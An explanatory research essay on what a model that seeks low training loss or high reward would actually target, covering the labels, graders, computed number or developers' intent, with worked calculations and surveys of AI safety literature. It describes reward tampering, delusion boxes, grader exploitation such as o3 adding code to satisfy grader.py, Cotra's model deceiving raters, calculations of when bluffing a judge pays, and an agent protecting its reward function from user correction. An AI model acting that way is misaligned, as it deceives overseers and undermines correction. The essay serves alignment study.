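# What a loss-seeking model would actually be aiming at

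## What a training loss is, and four things a model could take it to be

In machine learning, a loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a target. Training repeatedly computes the loss on examples and adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, to lower it. The model doesn't need to know that a loss exists. But large language models learn a lot about the world from their training text, including how companies build language models, and researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) have asked whether such a model might come to aim at low loss deliberately. It is unclear what that model would be aiming at. "Low loss" could mean a number in a computer's memory, the answers the computer checks the model's output against, the part of the world those answers came from, or whatever the developers were hoping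 to get. During training, these aims would mostly lead to the same behavior.

### Loss, labels and one step of training

The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy. Each input in the training data comes with a label, the target recorded for that input, right or wrong. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on the item is

loss = −log p(label | input)

or the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and the cost grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The label appears in this formula; the truth does not. In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the token (a word or part of one) that came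 next in the document.

Gradient descent turns the loss into a change of weights. For each weight it works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, then moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Teaching slides from Bryn Mawr College set up a case small enough to do by hand. A classifier must decide whether a text is positive in tone from two counts, 3 positive words and 2 negative ones, and the label is "positive". Its two weights and its constant term all start at zero, so it gives the label a probability of 0.5 and pays 0.693 nats. The slopes are −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5. With η at 0.1 the three parameters become 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the probability of the label rises to 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.40. The weight on negative words went up too, simply because negative words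 were present when the label was "positive". A single step strengthens whatever was active at the time, and only many varied examples sort the relevant features from the bystanders.

Reinforcement learning usually has no recorded answer to compare with. The model acts, for instance by writing a program, and a grader turns the result into a score. The grader may be a person, a reward model (a second network that imitates people's ratings) or a set of software tests. The score is the reward, and it plays the part of the loss with the sign reversed. Basic policy-gradient methods make each action more or less likely in proportion to the return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

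G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that such training might produce, points out that developers of language models commonly give one reward at the end, in which case every action in the attempt has the same return (leaving discounting aside).

An episode is the stretch of behavior that shares a score. It doesn't have to match one transcript. Redwood Research notes that if developers ask a model to check its own finished work and reward the checking separately, the checking is its own episode. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a study of whether models might fake good behavior during training, defines an episode by its incentives. The episode ends at the point after which training no longer penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

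### The network does not receive its loss

The loss changes the network, but the network does not normally receive it as an input. The forum post *Models Don't Get Reward* describes the order of events in reinforcement learning. The model acts over several episodes, a reward function rates its actions afterwards, and gradient descent then changes the parameters. When the model next acts, it has slightly different dispositions and no record of the score. Similarly, in pretraining, the model outputs probabilities, and the comparison with the label happens outside the model.

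Readers of the post raised fair exceptions. Many algorithms train a second component, a value function, directly on the rewards, and this component often shares weights with the part that acts. Decision Transformers, a less common design, take a reward figure as part of their input. One reader doubted the whole contrast, since a human brain also learns by having its connections changed, yet people say they experience rewards. Another replied that a brain remembers its earlier outputs, while a network in training has only its changed weights to connect one episode with the next.

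A model can also get information about scoring through its ordinary input. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives hand-picked examples from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. In one, a user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata shows that a grader rewards even ones, and the model sets the user's request aside. In another, a model finds a file named grader.py in its working directory and adds irrelevant code because the file checks for it. Even in these cases, the model receives text about a grader and has to understand it as such before it can act on it. A model that seeks low loss must therefore do so through a concept in its own picture of the world. Training shapes that concept only indirectly, through the behavior it leads to. Carlsmith, citing Alex Turner among others,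 stresses that training a model on reward does not settle whether reward becomes its goal.

### What makes a model a loss-seeker

A loss-seeker is a model that chooses outputs because it expects them to bring low loss, under some understanding of what "the loss" is. A reward-seeker is the reinforcement-learning version. The definition follows *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, where an "X-seeker" is a tendency within a model that favors the actions it believes will lead to X. This definition is meant to predict behavior, without implying that some identifiable part of the network holds a belief or a desire.

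Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. They allow that a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward, so scoring well is not enough to qualify. They also say that the degree of reward-seeking varies with the setting. A model might follow habits of helpfulness in ordinary chat but reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training. Carlsmith compares the reward-seeker to an engineer at a widget company who works for good performance reviews, while a colleague just tries to make good widgets. The reviews guide the first engineer's work whether the engineer likes them for their own sake or wants the raise that comes with them.

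A person can work for a good review only if they know that reviews happen. The corresponding knowledge in a model is called situational awareness, which means knowing that it is a trained model and how its training and testing work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes this as the skill of identifying which general knowledge applies to oneself and one's current context, and using it to choose actions. The skill comes in degrees and doesn't imply consciousness. A model might know every textbook fact about gradient descent without ever connecting those facts to the text it is processing. *Taken out of context* (2023) gives a formal definition of situational awareness for language models. It states one condition of that definition in terms of a reward function and adds that a loss function could be used instead.

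A model could conceivably value something like reward without knowing that it is a model. Carlsmith imagines one that believes it is a giraffe. But to pursue its loss competently, a model needs at least a rough idea of what scores it and when.

How soon a model acquires that idea depends on its training. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that situational awareness helps only slightly with predicting the next token, for example in modeling how developers filtered the data, or in predicting text about AI companies or text that the model itself wrote. Jacob Pfau replied that the benefit should grow as developers clean their datasets more strictly. Reinforcement learning encourages situational awareness more, because the model acts and its actions have consequences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation,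 and oversight*, measured how often o3 remarked during alignment tests that it was in such a test. Over part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks.

### Four candidates, from the developers to the computer

A model that aims at low loss must be aiming at something in the world, the referent of its aim. The chain of causes that ends in a weight update contains four candidates for that referent.

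The chain starts with the developers' intent, meaning what the people training the model wanted it to do, as distinct from what they scored. A model that understood its loss this way would treat the score as an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted, and would try to do what they wanted. In practice, it might be hard to tell from a model that does the task with no interest in its loss. Intent also differs from what Carlsmith calls the specified goal, which is the thing the scoring rewards as long as nobody tampers with it. Developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins have specified gold coins, whatever they hoped for. Carlsmith admits that the line between the thing rewarded and the process of rewarding it also blurs quickly.

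Developers then need data. The data-generating process is the part of the world the data come from, together with the procedure for collecting them. It includes the people who write web pages, the publishers of answer keys, and the software that gathers and filters their text. Hubinger and colleagues use the word "camera" for the mapping that a predictor assumes between states of the world and the data it must predict. One of their examples is a camera that shows whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. In reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent to the data-generating process is the people behind the grader, such as the raters whose judgments trained the reward model or the engineers who wrote the tests.

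The training process leaves labels on disk, and the loss formula compares the model's output with them. Grader verdicts play the same role in reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that minimizes its cross-entropy loss as tracking which data points are in the training set and assuming that it is now in training. It needs that assumption because there is no label to match after training. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?*, a forum discussion of an earlier OpenAI language model, raises the same problem. The question offered several readings of the task, including predicting the next word of typical 2019 internet text and predicting the next word of a random sample from the training dataset. One reply chose the random sample and accepted that, for text outside the dataset, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received. The questioner worried that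 a model could then never count as failing at its objective on new text.

The last candidate is the computed number itself, the loss or reward as a value in a machine. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to take it seriously: an idealized agent that must learn its goal from what it observes may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied its developers, and no observation can refute this. The number also exists in more than one copy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a model that wants a high reward in the log files and edits the logs without changing the reward used for training. The model gets what it wants, but training does not reinforce the tendency. A model that cared about the reward used in the weight update would overwrite that value instead, even if the log still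 showed a failure. With cross-entropy, the update depends on the slope of the loss, so overwriting the stored loss value afterwards would not change the update.

The words a model uses are a poor guide to which of these it has in mind. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found "reward", "grade" and "score" used more or less interchangeably in the o3 transcripts. Alex Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, lists three ways a model might think of reward, as what the grader wants, as what will update its weights, or as the number in a particular memory location. He explains in a forum comment that he does not mean his notion of a reward-seeker to distinguish among them. Carlsmith also treats the parts of the reward process as a unit for most purposes, because during training a model that does well by one almost always does well by the others, but he warns that models attached to different parts might behave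 very differently in new situations.

### A worked example: 17 × 24

Suppose the prompt "17 × 24 =" occurs 10,000 times in a dataset. The correct answer is 408, but 400 of the labels (4%) say 418 because of an error in one publisher's answer key. If we treat each answer as a single token, the losses in nats are as follows.

| What the model does | Loss when the label is 408 | Loss when the label is 418 | Average loss |
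|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the process: 0.96 on 408, 0.04 on 418 | 0.041 | 3.219 | 0.168 |
| Gives the intended answer: 0.999 on 408, 0.001 on 418 | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.277 |
| Recognizes the faulty items and copies the error there | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

The model that gives the intended answer does better on 9,600 of the items but has a higher average loss because of the other 400. Greater confidence in the truth would raise its average loss further, to about 0.55 if it put a probability of 0.999999 on 408. Gradient descent will therefore push its confidence down toward 0.96. A model that sees only the bare prompt can't get its average loss below 0.168, because the prompt doesn't predict the remaining variation in the labels.

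A model can get below that figure if something in the input marks the faulty items. For example, the publisher's heading might appear above the sum in those 400 cases. A model that notices the heading can put nearly all its probability on 418 there and on 408 everywhere else. A model aiming at the labels would do this, but so would a model aiming at the process, because the heading is good evidence about which answer key the item came from. The two aims lead to different answers only if something happens to the labels after collection. If a technician's script had changed every 418 in the file to 419, and the model knew it, a model aiming at the labels would answer 419 under that heading, while a model aiming at the publisher's output would still answer 418. One could reply that the script is part of the collection procedure, since the boundary between process and label depends on where one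 takes the process to stop.

A model that could edit the stored loss could set it to zero and output anything. Models have no such opportunity in ordinary pretraining, where they only produce probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent that can run commands on the same machine as its tests may well have one.

### Three outcomes

Wireheading means raising one's score by taking control of the score, or of the channel that carries it, instead of doing the task. In the arithmetic example, writing the zero into memory is wireheading. Papers define the term differently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, and gives separate names to changing the reward function and to feeding it false inputs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any manipulation of the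 measurement process and classes it as one kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the developers did not want.

In grader exploitation, the model leaves the scoring system alone and produces outputs that the grader scores highly although they are not what the developers wanted. For example, it answers 418 because it has worked out that the answer key is wrong. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recounts a well-known physical case, in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This counts as exploitation because the gripper showed the grader a misleading picture without altering anything in the scoring system, though some writers would call it tampering with inputs.

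Benign behavior is doing the task as the developers meant it, even when something else would score better. Asked for 17 × 24, the model answers 408 and accepts the higher loss on the mislabeled items. Aiming at the developers' intent leads to this behavior most directly, but a model that aims at the computed number will also answer 408 if it sees only correct labels and has no way to tamper with the number. A model that aims at the data-generating process is harder to classify. It has no reason to take over the scoring or mislead a grader, but if its answers follow its probabilities, it will still tell four in every hundred users that the answer is 418.

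## The view that it would aim at the computed number

Of the four candidates, the computed number is the furthest from anything the developers wanted, but it is the closest to the model, and the case for it rests on that closeness. A learner finds out what to do through signals. It has access only to the signals, not to what their senders mean by them, so it may come to aim at the signals themselves. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, develops this idea into a formal argument about an idealized reinforcement learning agent that sees its reward, forms theories about where the reward comes from, and plans far ahead to get more of it.

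### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen explains the central thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. The box removes the usual worry about measuring the wrong thing, but its number still has to reach the agent. So someone points a camera at the box, and a text-recognition program turns the image into a number that the agent receives as its reward. Cohen thinks typing in "make the world better" instead wouldn't help, because he has seen no convincing way to turn that sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly.

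After a while, at least two theories fit the agent's record of its actions and rewards equally well. The reward equals the number on the box according to the distal theory, and the number the camera records according to the proximal theory. An agent that maximizes its reward under the distal theory improves the world, but under the proximal theory it could do just as well by putting a picture of the numeral 1 in front of the lens.

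The theories make different predictions only when something comes between the box and the camera, so the agent can test them by holding up a sheet of paper with a different number on it. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper has 0.9 on it, the camera reads the paper and the agent gets 0.9, so the distal theory has failed. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* argues that the agent would from then on concentrate on raising the number its camera sees.

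No experiment can refute the proximal theory, because the agent would have to receive a reward that followed the box while the camera recorded something else, and the wiring rules that out. The same problem arises with less contrived signals, such as a reward that people send because something in the world pleased them. Since people sent every reward the agent has received, those rewards also fit the theory that people were pleased by sending them. To refute that theory, the agent would need evidence that people sent a reward and were displeased, but it learns about their pleasure only through rewards.

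One of the podcast's hosts suggested staging the paper trick during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent also requires a channel, such as a button that cancels a reward. The proximal theory then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which is slightly longer but fits just as well. He conceded that enough such complications might make the proximal theory so unwieldy that the agent never considers it, and said he'd be interested in people trying this.

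The paper test shows that the reward follows the camera, but not that people wanted a high number on the camera. An agent that treated its reward as a report about something else could conclude that it had made the report false. The test therefore changes the agent's target only if the agent is pursuing the reward itself, or has no independent way to tell a true report from a false one.

### What the argument assumes

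The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first is that the agent forms theories about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would. The second is that it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. For example, a test isn't worth running if one theory is a billion times likelier than the other and only the next five rewards matter, but it is if the theories are about equally plausible, the agent has a long future ahead, and the test sacrifices little reward. The third and fourth assumptions are that the agent has no strong built-in bias against the near theory and that the test does sacrifice little reward. The last two, which bear on what a number-seeker would do to protect its number, are that an agent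 with enough possible actions could probably secure control of its reward and that it would beat the people trying to stop it.

The argument that the model would aim at the number rather than the world depends mostly on the assumption about bias. Cohen accepts that this assumption fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating a chess game and a memory cell that records the winner, so a chess program would reasonably never consider the longer theory. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the theory that reward comes from the recorded number adds little complexity. Cohen also expects developers to build such agents on top of pretrained models of the world. In this respect a language model is more like his agent than like a chess program,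 because it has been trained on a great deal of text about servers, graders and log files before its reinforcement learning begins.

Cohen adds that dismissing a reasonable theory without evidence is dogmatic, and that dogmatism tends to make an agent less competent. This argument is less convincing, because an agent can have an accurate picture of the camera and still care about the box, and a firm attachment to a goal needn't distort its judgment about facts. But Cohen is confident in the assumption. In figures he deliberately tilted toward safety, he gave a 10% chance that it would fail for at least three-quarters of the very advanced agents that developers run without trying to avoid the problem.

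Cohen takes some other exceptions more seriously. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has less reason to experiment, because an experiment uses up a large share of the time that matters to it. He has also designed a pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst outcome that its plausible theories allow and so avoids novel experiments. He thinks the argument might happen not to apply to some developers' agents, because those developers already use training methods that keep an agent close to imitating people. He expects those methods to become much less useful once agents surpass people in general.

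### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), reached a similar conclusion by giving agents a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite what it observes. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Hutter's idealized mathematical agent, which considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the world's response passes through that program before the agent sees it. The initial program leaves the response unchanged.

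The reinforcement learner's observation contains a reward between 0 and 1, so the agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r the average reward it expects in that case if it leaves the box alone. Then

value of using the box > P × 1

value of leaving it alone < P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

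The agent will certainly use the box once P exceeds 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that does its job better, with r = 0.9, has a threshold of about 0.91 because it has less to gain from the box. The agent switches at these values of P at the latest, because the calculation assumes that if the box doesn't exist, pursuing it earns nothing and honest work earns a perfect reward. If honest work earns 0.5 either way, the agent switches at a P of 0.5 at the latest.

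*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves that an agent does best by tampering if it knows it can. Tampering always yields a reward of 1, and honest work yields at most r, which is below 1. An agent that works honestly for one step loses at least 1 − r and can't make up the loss later, because no later step can yield more than 1. The result doesn't depend on the discount γ, so even a very short-sighted agent tampers. This is compatible with Cohen's view that short-sighted agents are safer, because the proof assumes that tampering is always available and immediately rewarded, while Cohen has in mind schemes that take long preparation.

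Among Ring and Orseau's agents, the prediction-seeker most resembles a model that wants low loss in pretraining. It scores 1 when it correctly predicts its next input and 0 when it doesn't. The number of mistakes it makes while learning to predict an environment is roughly −log of the probability it initially gave that environment. The many possible environments with a delusion box together start with more probability than the single true environment, so the agent needs fewer mistakes to become convinced that it has a box than to work out how the rest of the world behaves. Once the environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining probability, the agent programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, such as an endless run of zeros, and its predictions stop failing.

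The prediction-seeker also stops learning about the world, because its score depends on its whole input and it has to replace all of it. The reinforcement learner can overwrite just the reward and keep reading everything else. In the arithmetic example, a box that turned every label into 408 would reduce the loss to zero, but so would one that turned every label into 7. A language model in ordinary pretraining has no such box, since its predictions don't change the text that comes next.

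Giving the agent a definite goal doesn't help if the agent checks the goal through its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker values success half as much for every extra step it takes. If it could fake the sight of success in three steps, while real success took ten, it would use the box as soon as P exceeded 2^(3 − 10), which is less than 1%. Only their knowledge-seeker resists the box. It looks for observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and the output of its own program rules out very few. So high intelligence alone doesn't lead an agent to use the box. The agents that use it have goals they can satisfy by arranging their own inputs.

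### Which number?

In these models, the reward is a single input, so it is clear which number the agent maximizes. A real training run computes and stores several such numbers, including the copy in the log files and the copy used to update the weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests placing each possible aim on a graph of causes and effects. On such a graph, the copy used in the update causes a change in the weights, while the logged copy has no further effect until someone reads it or trains on it.

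The reward itself doesn't always set the size of the update either. In the experiments in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the training code first subtracted a running average of past rewards from the current reward. Suppose that average is 0.2 when a model gains control of its reward and starts setting it to 1 every round, and that each new average gives nine-tenths of the weight to the old one. The difference is 0.8 in the first round, about 0.28 ten rounds later and about 0.01 after forty. A model that aims for high reward still gets the maximum every round, but a model that aims to have training reinforce its behavior soon gets almost nothing. It would need rewards that stay well above the running average, which is impossible for long when the maximum is 1.

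Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a related distinction between wanting high reward on the current episode and wanting high reinforcement for each action. The difference matters for bargaining with such a model. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that developers can easily satisfy an AI that wants a high score from a grader, and can do so without changing the deployed model's weights. An AI that wants its behavior reinforced, however, wants actual weight updates.

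Cohen's argument does favor one of these numbers, the value that the agent's algorithm treats as reward, provided that the agent can observe it. A host of Hear This Idea asked him about theories that place reward even nearer to the agent than the camera, and he agreed that the agent could consider one on which reward is the value in a particular memory cell. The box, the camera, the wire and the memory cell form a chain, and the agent can test any two links by interfering somewhere between them. Each test favors the nearer link, and the chain ends at the value the algorithm uses. A log file is not part of the chain, so an agent that altered only the log would see no change in its reward.

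### Agents that see their reward, and models that do not

AIXI receives an observation and a reward after each action, as explained in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write out the procedure for a standard agent of this type, which is built to pursue reward. The agent uses a model to predict future rewards, calculates the expected total for every available policy (a rule for choosing actions), and follows the policy with the highest total.

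A language model usually doesn't see its reward or run a procedure like this. Nothing in its training requires it to predict a reward before it acts. This holds even when a model sets its own score. In the self-grading experiments, the model wrote a grade, and the training code used it to update the weights.

Suppose a language model in training tries its own version of the paper test. It makes the test software report a pass for a program that doesn't work, to find out whether its reward follows the report or the quality of the program. The episode ends, the weights change, and the model begins its next episode with no memory of the attempt. If the false pass earned a reward, the model is now somewhat more inclined to fake a pass. It has picked up a habit but hasn't learned a result it could reason from, let alone whether the number that mattered was in the report, a log file or a memory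 cell.

The contrast is weaker for models that act over many steps. A coding agent can run tests, read the results and plan its next move around them within one episode. Cohen bases his reply to skeptics on cases like this, imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out early what counts as success, which means treating something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. Cohen says it makes no difference whether we call that observation "reward", since the agent still treats it as evidence and can interfere with it. A chatbot might treat a user's words "perfect, that's great" in the same way, and could then try to get those words by means other than good work.

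This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the argument applies only to agents with a reward input, but it changes the conclusion, because the score on the screen and the user's praise are not the loss or reward that training computes. They may correlate with it during training, and they can still be present after deployment, even if nobody is computing a reward then. A model that learns to chase signals of success within an episode would be prone to something like wireheading, but it would be aiming at the signals it can see. To aim at the number used in the weight update, it would have to infer from its general knowledge that such a number exists, and care about it without ever having seen it.

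If developers stop training the weights at deployment, the model also loses the opportunity to experiment. Cohen accepts that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the test that distinguishes the near theory from the far one, but he doubts that developers will give up continual learning without a good reason, because he expects it to be extremely useful for advanced agents. A model with fixed weights would still regain part of what the test requires if it read and remembered the results of earlier attempts, through notes or a long context.

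### Judging the future by the present reward function

Even an agent that plans over rewards doesn't have to aim at the number. Everitt and colleagues show this with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting makes each rock worth +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The user wants diamonds. The settings initially reward rocks by mistake, but the user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the settings itself by walking onto them. A standard agent sets both to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike, because it plans for the total reward it predicts it will receive, whichever settings produce it.

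Alternatively, the agent can judge imagined futures by its current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. If k is the present moment and t a later one, the standard agent adds up R(state at t; function at t), while this agent adds up R(state at t; function at k). A flipped setting would raise the rewards this agent receives later, but not the value its current function gives to the future. The two agents could have the same reward function and history, but the standard agent aims for a high output, while this one aims for states of the world that its current function scores highly.

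The second agent treats its settings differently depending on whether it considers its own future behavior. If it foresees that a changed reward function would make it act differently later, it has a reason to protect the function it has, so in the grid world it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though it would always follow its present function, it has no reason to change or protect it, so it lets the user correct the settings and gathers diamonds as intended. This indifference holds provided that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores states of the world without regard to which reward function is in place at the time. Everitt and colleagues expect that real systems will often meet these conditions only in part. For example, an agent might gain by changing its reward function if others could inspect the function and would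 then trust the agent more.

Cohen thinks the method of Everitt and colleagues solves a problem that an agent planning with a model of the world would not have had. He argues that if such an agent already knows its reward function, it doesn't need to model how its actions could change the function, so it would never plan to change it. He is more worried about tampering with the function's inputs, which the method alone does not prevent. In another version of their grid world, the reward function receives a view of only the four squares above and to the right of the agent, and the agent can attach fake diamonds to this view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area. The present reward function rates this plan as highly as any later function would, because it scores the view it receives. A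 delusion box works the same way.

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. A reward function with access to the full history of actions and observations could reward only the exact moves that do the job, but whoever writes it must already know those moves. The other remedy, from Bill Hibbard, applies the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. Taping a fake diamond to the lens doesn't make the agent believe that there is another diamond, so it gains nothing. Cohen objects that the agent must already know its environment for this to work, which would require people to write an accurate model of the world by hand. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, allow for unknown environments as long as the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. But if the reward function misinterprets some of the agent's beliefs, the agent can score highly by coming to hold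 those beliefs.

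## The view that it would aim at the labels or the grader's verdicts

In most language model training, the score comes from a stored answer or a grader. A model could care about matching the answer, or about the grader's verdict, without caring about the number computed from it. Some writers group these aims together because they are so closely tied. Redwood Research calls a model reward-seeking if it pursues either the literal reward variable or "the score the reward-model would assign". Carlsmith likewise includes models that value a high rating from the reward model or good-looking sensor data, such as a coffee-making robot that wants its sensors to show coffee being made well.

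Carlsmith takes such aims seriously partly because they are hard to train away. If a model valued satisfying its curiosity, developers could weaken that motive by training it on tasks in which curiosity lowers the score. But they can't set a task in which getting a good rating earns a bad rating. This argument supports all reward-related aims, not just the verdict. Models can read about verdicts, though, which favors the verdict over the number. Prompts sometimes contain grading notes or test files, as in the o3 examples, and a model's training text contains many examples of people trying to please examiners, editors and bosses.

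### A stored label and a live judge

The model can only predict a stored label, because the label exists before the model responds, but it can also influence a live judge's verdict, which depends on what the model wrote.

The agent that minimizes its cross-entropy loss, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, has the first kind of target. It assumes that it is in training and picks the output with the lowest expected loss. If q is the probability that the agent privately gives to each possible label, and p is the probability it outputs, then

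expected loss = −Σ q(label) × log p(label)

which is lowest when p equals q. The agent therefore does best by stating its real beliefs about the label. In the arithmetic example, it hedges between 408 and 418 unless the publisher's heading gives the error away.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider an agent that maximizes its accuracy over the long run. That agent might make a bad prediction now to make later ones easier. For example, it could start a repetitive pattern if its own outputs became part of its later inputs. An agent that minimizes the loss on each item separately has no reason to do this.

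A model that aims to pass a live grader would behave differently from one that matches labels. Suppose graders want a single answer to 17 × 24, and 4% of them hold the faulty answer key, which lists 418. Answering 408 passes 96% of the time and answering 418 passes 4% of the time, so a model that wants to pass answers 408 unless it can tell that this grader has the faulty key. The label-matcher hedges between the two answers. A model that aims at verdicts therefore copies the errors it can foresee and ignores the rest.

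Copying an error doesn't prove that a model has this aim. Redwood Research's definition excludes rote habits, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty test cases. One way to distinguish the aim from a habit would be to tell the model that the developers have repaired the tests. A model aiming at the verdict would change its answer, but a habit might persist.

### Cotra's scenario

The best-known account of a model that tries to score well with its judges is in Cotra (2022), *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally uses reinforcement learning to train it on many kinds of difficult work. People score much of this work, sometimes relying on measures such as points in a game. Cotra assumes that Magma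 builds the most powerful model it can and takes only the obvious safety precautions.

Alex comes to understand its raters well because it constantly works with people and receives their feedback. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades. Alex uses this knowledge for what Cotra calls "playing the training game". It makes its behavior look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever that conflicts with getting more reward.

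The conflicts arise because raters make predictable mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding or softening any discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. Modern raters presumably have their own false beliefs. Alex can also earn reward by seeming more hardworking or sympathetic than it is, much as a barista earns bigger tips by being charming. It can neglect whatever raters don't notice. Asked to manage Magma's supply chain, it might improve everyday efficiency, which is easy to see, and leave the company exposed to rare but very costly shortages.

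Cotra argues that an honest and obedient model can at best tie with one that plays the training game, and only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could see that deception would score better. If there are even a few such situations, the best strategy is to behave well and watch for them.

This shows what the scoring favors, which may differ from what the model wants. When a reader asked why training would make a model value reward, Cotra replied that she was agnostic about that and was making a claim about behavior. Carlsmith makes a related point with an example from Kelsey Piper. Asked whether it wants to help humans, a model can give a cheerful yes or a long, uneasy account of how little its motives resemble human ones. Raters would probably prefer the first answer even if the second were true. Training would then push any model toward the cheerful answer, even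 one that had never thought about raters. Flattery is therefore weak evidence that a model aims at the grader's verdicts. It would be stronger evidence if it changed with the model's beliefs about who was judging.

### Better judges and harsher penalties

Using better-informed judges might not make a model honest. Cotra imagines that Alex answers questions for people who think the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round score its honesty. Developers could repeat this at many levels, with sixth graders judging answers given to third graders, ninth graders judging answers given to sixth graders, and so on. They would hope that Alex learned always to be honest, in case someone better informed was scoring. But Alex would know that the series has to stop somewhere. It could identify the best-informed judges Magma could plausibly employ and always tailor its answers to them. In the 1400s,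 those would have been the Church's most brilliant scholars, who would still have rejected some truths.

Developers could also require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where people can easily check a proof or a demonstration. In policy, economics and much of biology, the evidence leaves more room for interpretation, and the most persuasive argument may be wrong. A model aiming at a good verdict would put its effort into solving the problem or arguing for its answer, whichever raised the score more.

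A small calculation shows when persuasion pays. Suppose a model can admit that it only half solved a problem and earn 0.5, or present a wrong solution convincingly and earn 1 unless the judge spots the flaw. If d is the chance that the judge spots it, and a caught bluff earns 0, bluffing pays on average when

1 − d > 0.5

or whenever d is below 0.5. If a caught bluff costs the model a full point, bluffing earns (1 − d) − d, and pays only when d is below 0.25. The penalty makes the model more honest over a range of cases, but it also gives the model more reason to judge accurately which flaws people will miss. Cotra makes the same prediction about Alex: penalizing the bad behavior that Magma discovers would mainly teach Alex to avoid behavior that people could plausibly discover.

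### The diamond in the vault

The problem can arise without a scheming model or biased raters. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case where the people answering the training questions never make a mistake. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose results they would approve of.

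Some of those actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, and the video could look the same in both cases. A reader of the forum post about this work, *ARC's first technical report*, observed that a system optimizing for approval may even be more likely to choose the second kind, because controlling what the camera sees is easier than controlling everything else.

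The predictor must represent the swap somehow, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple scenarios, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

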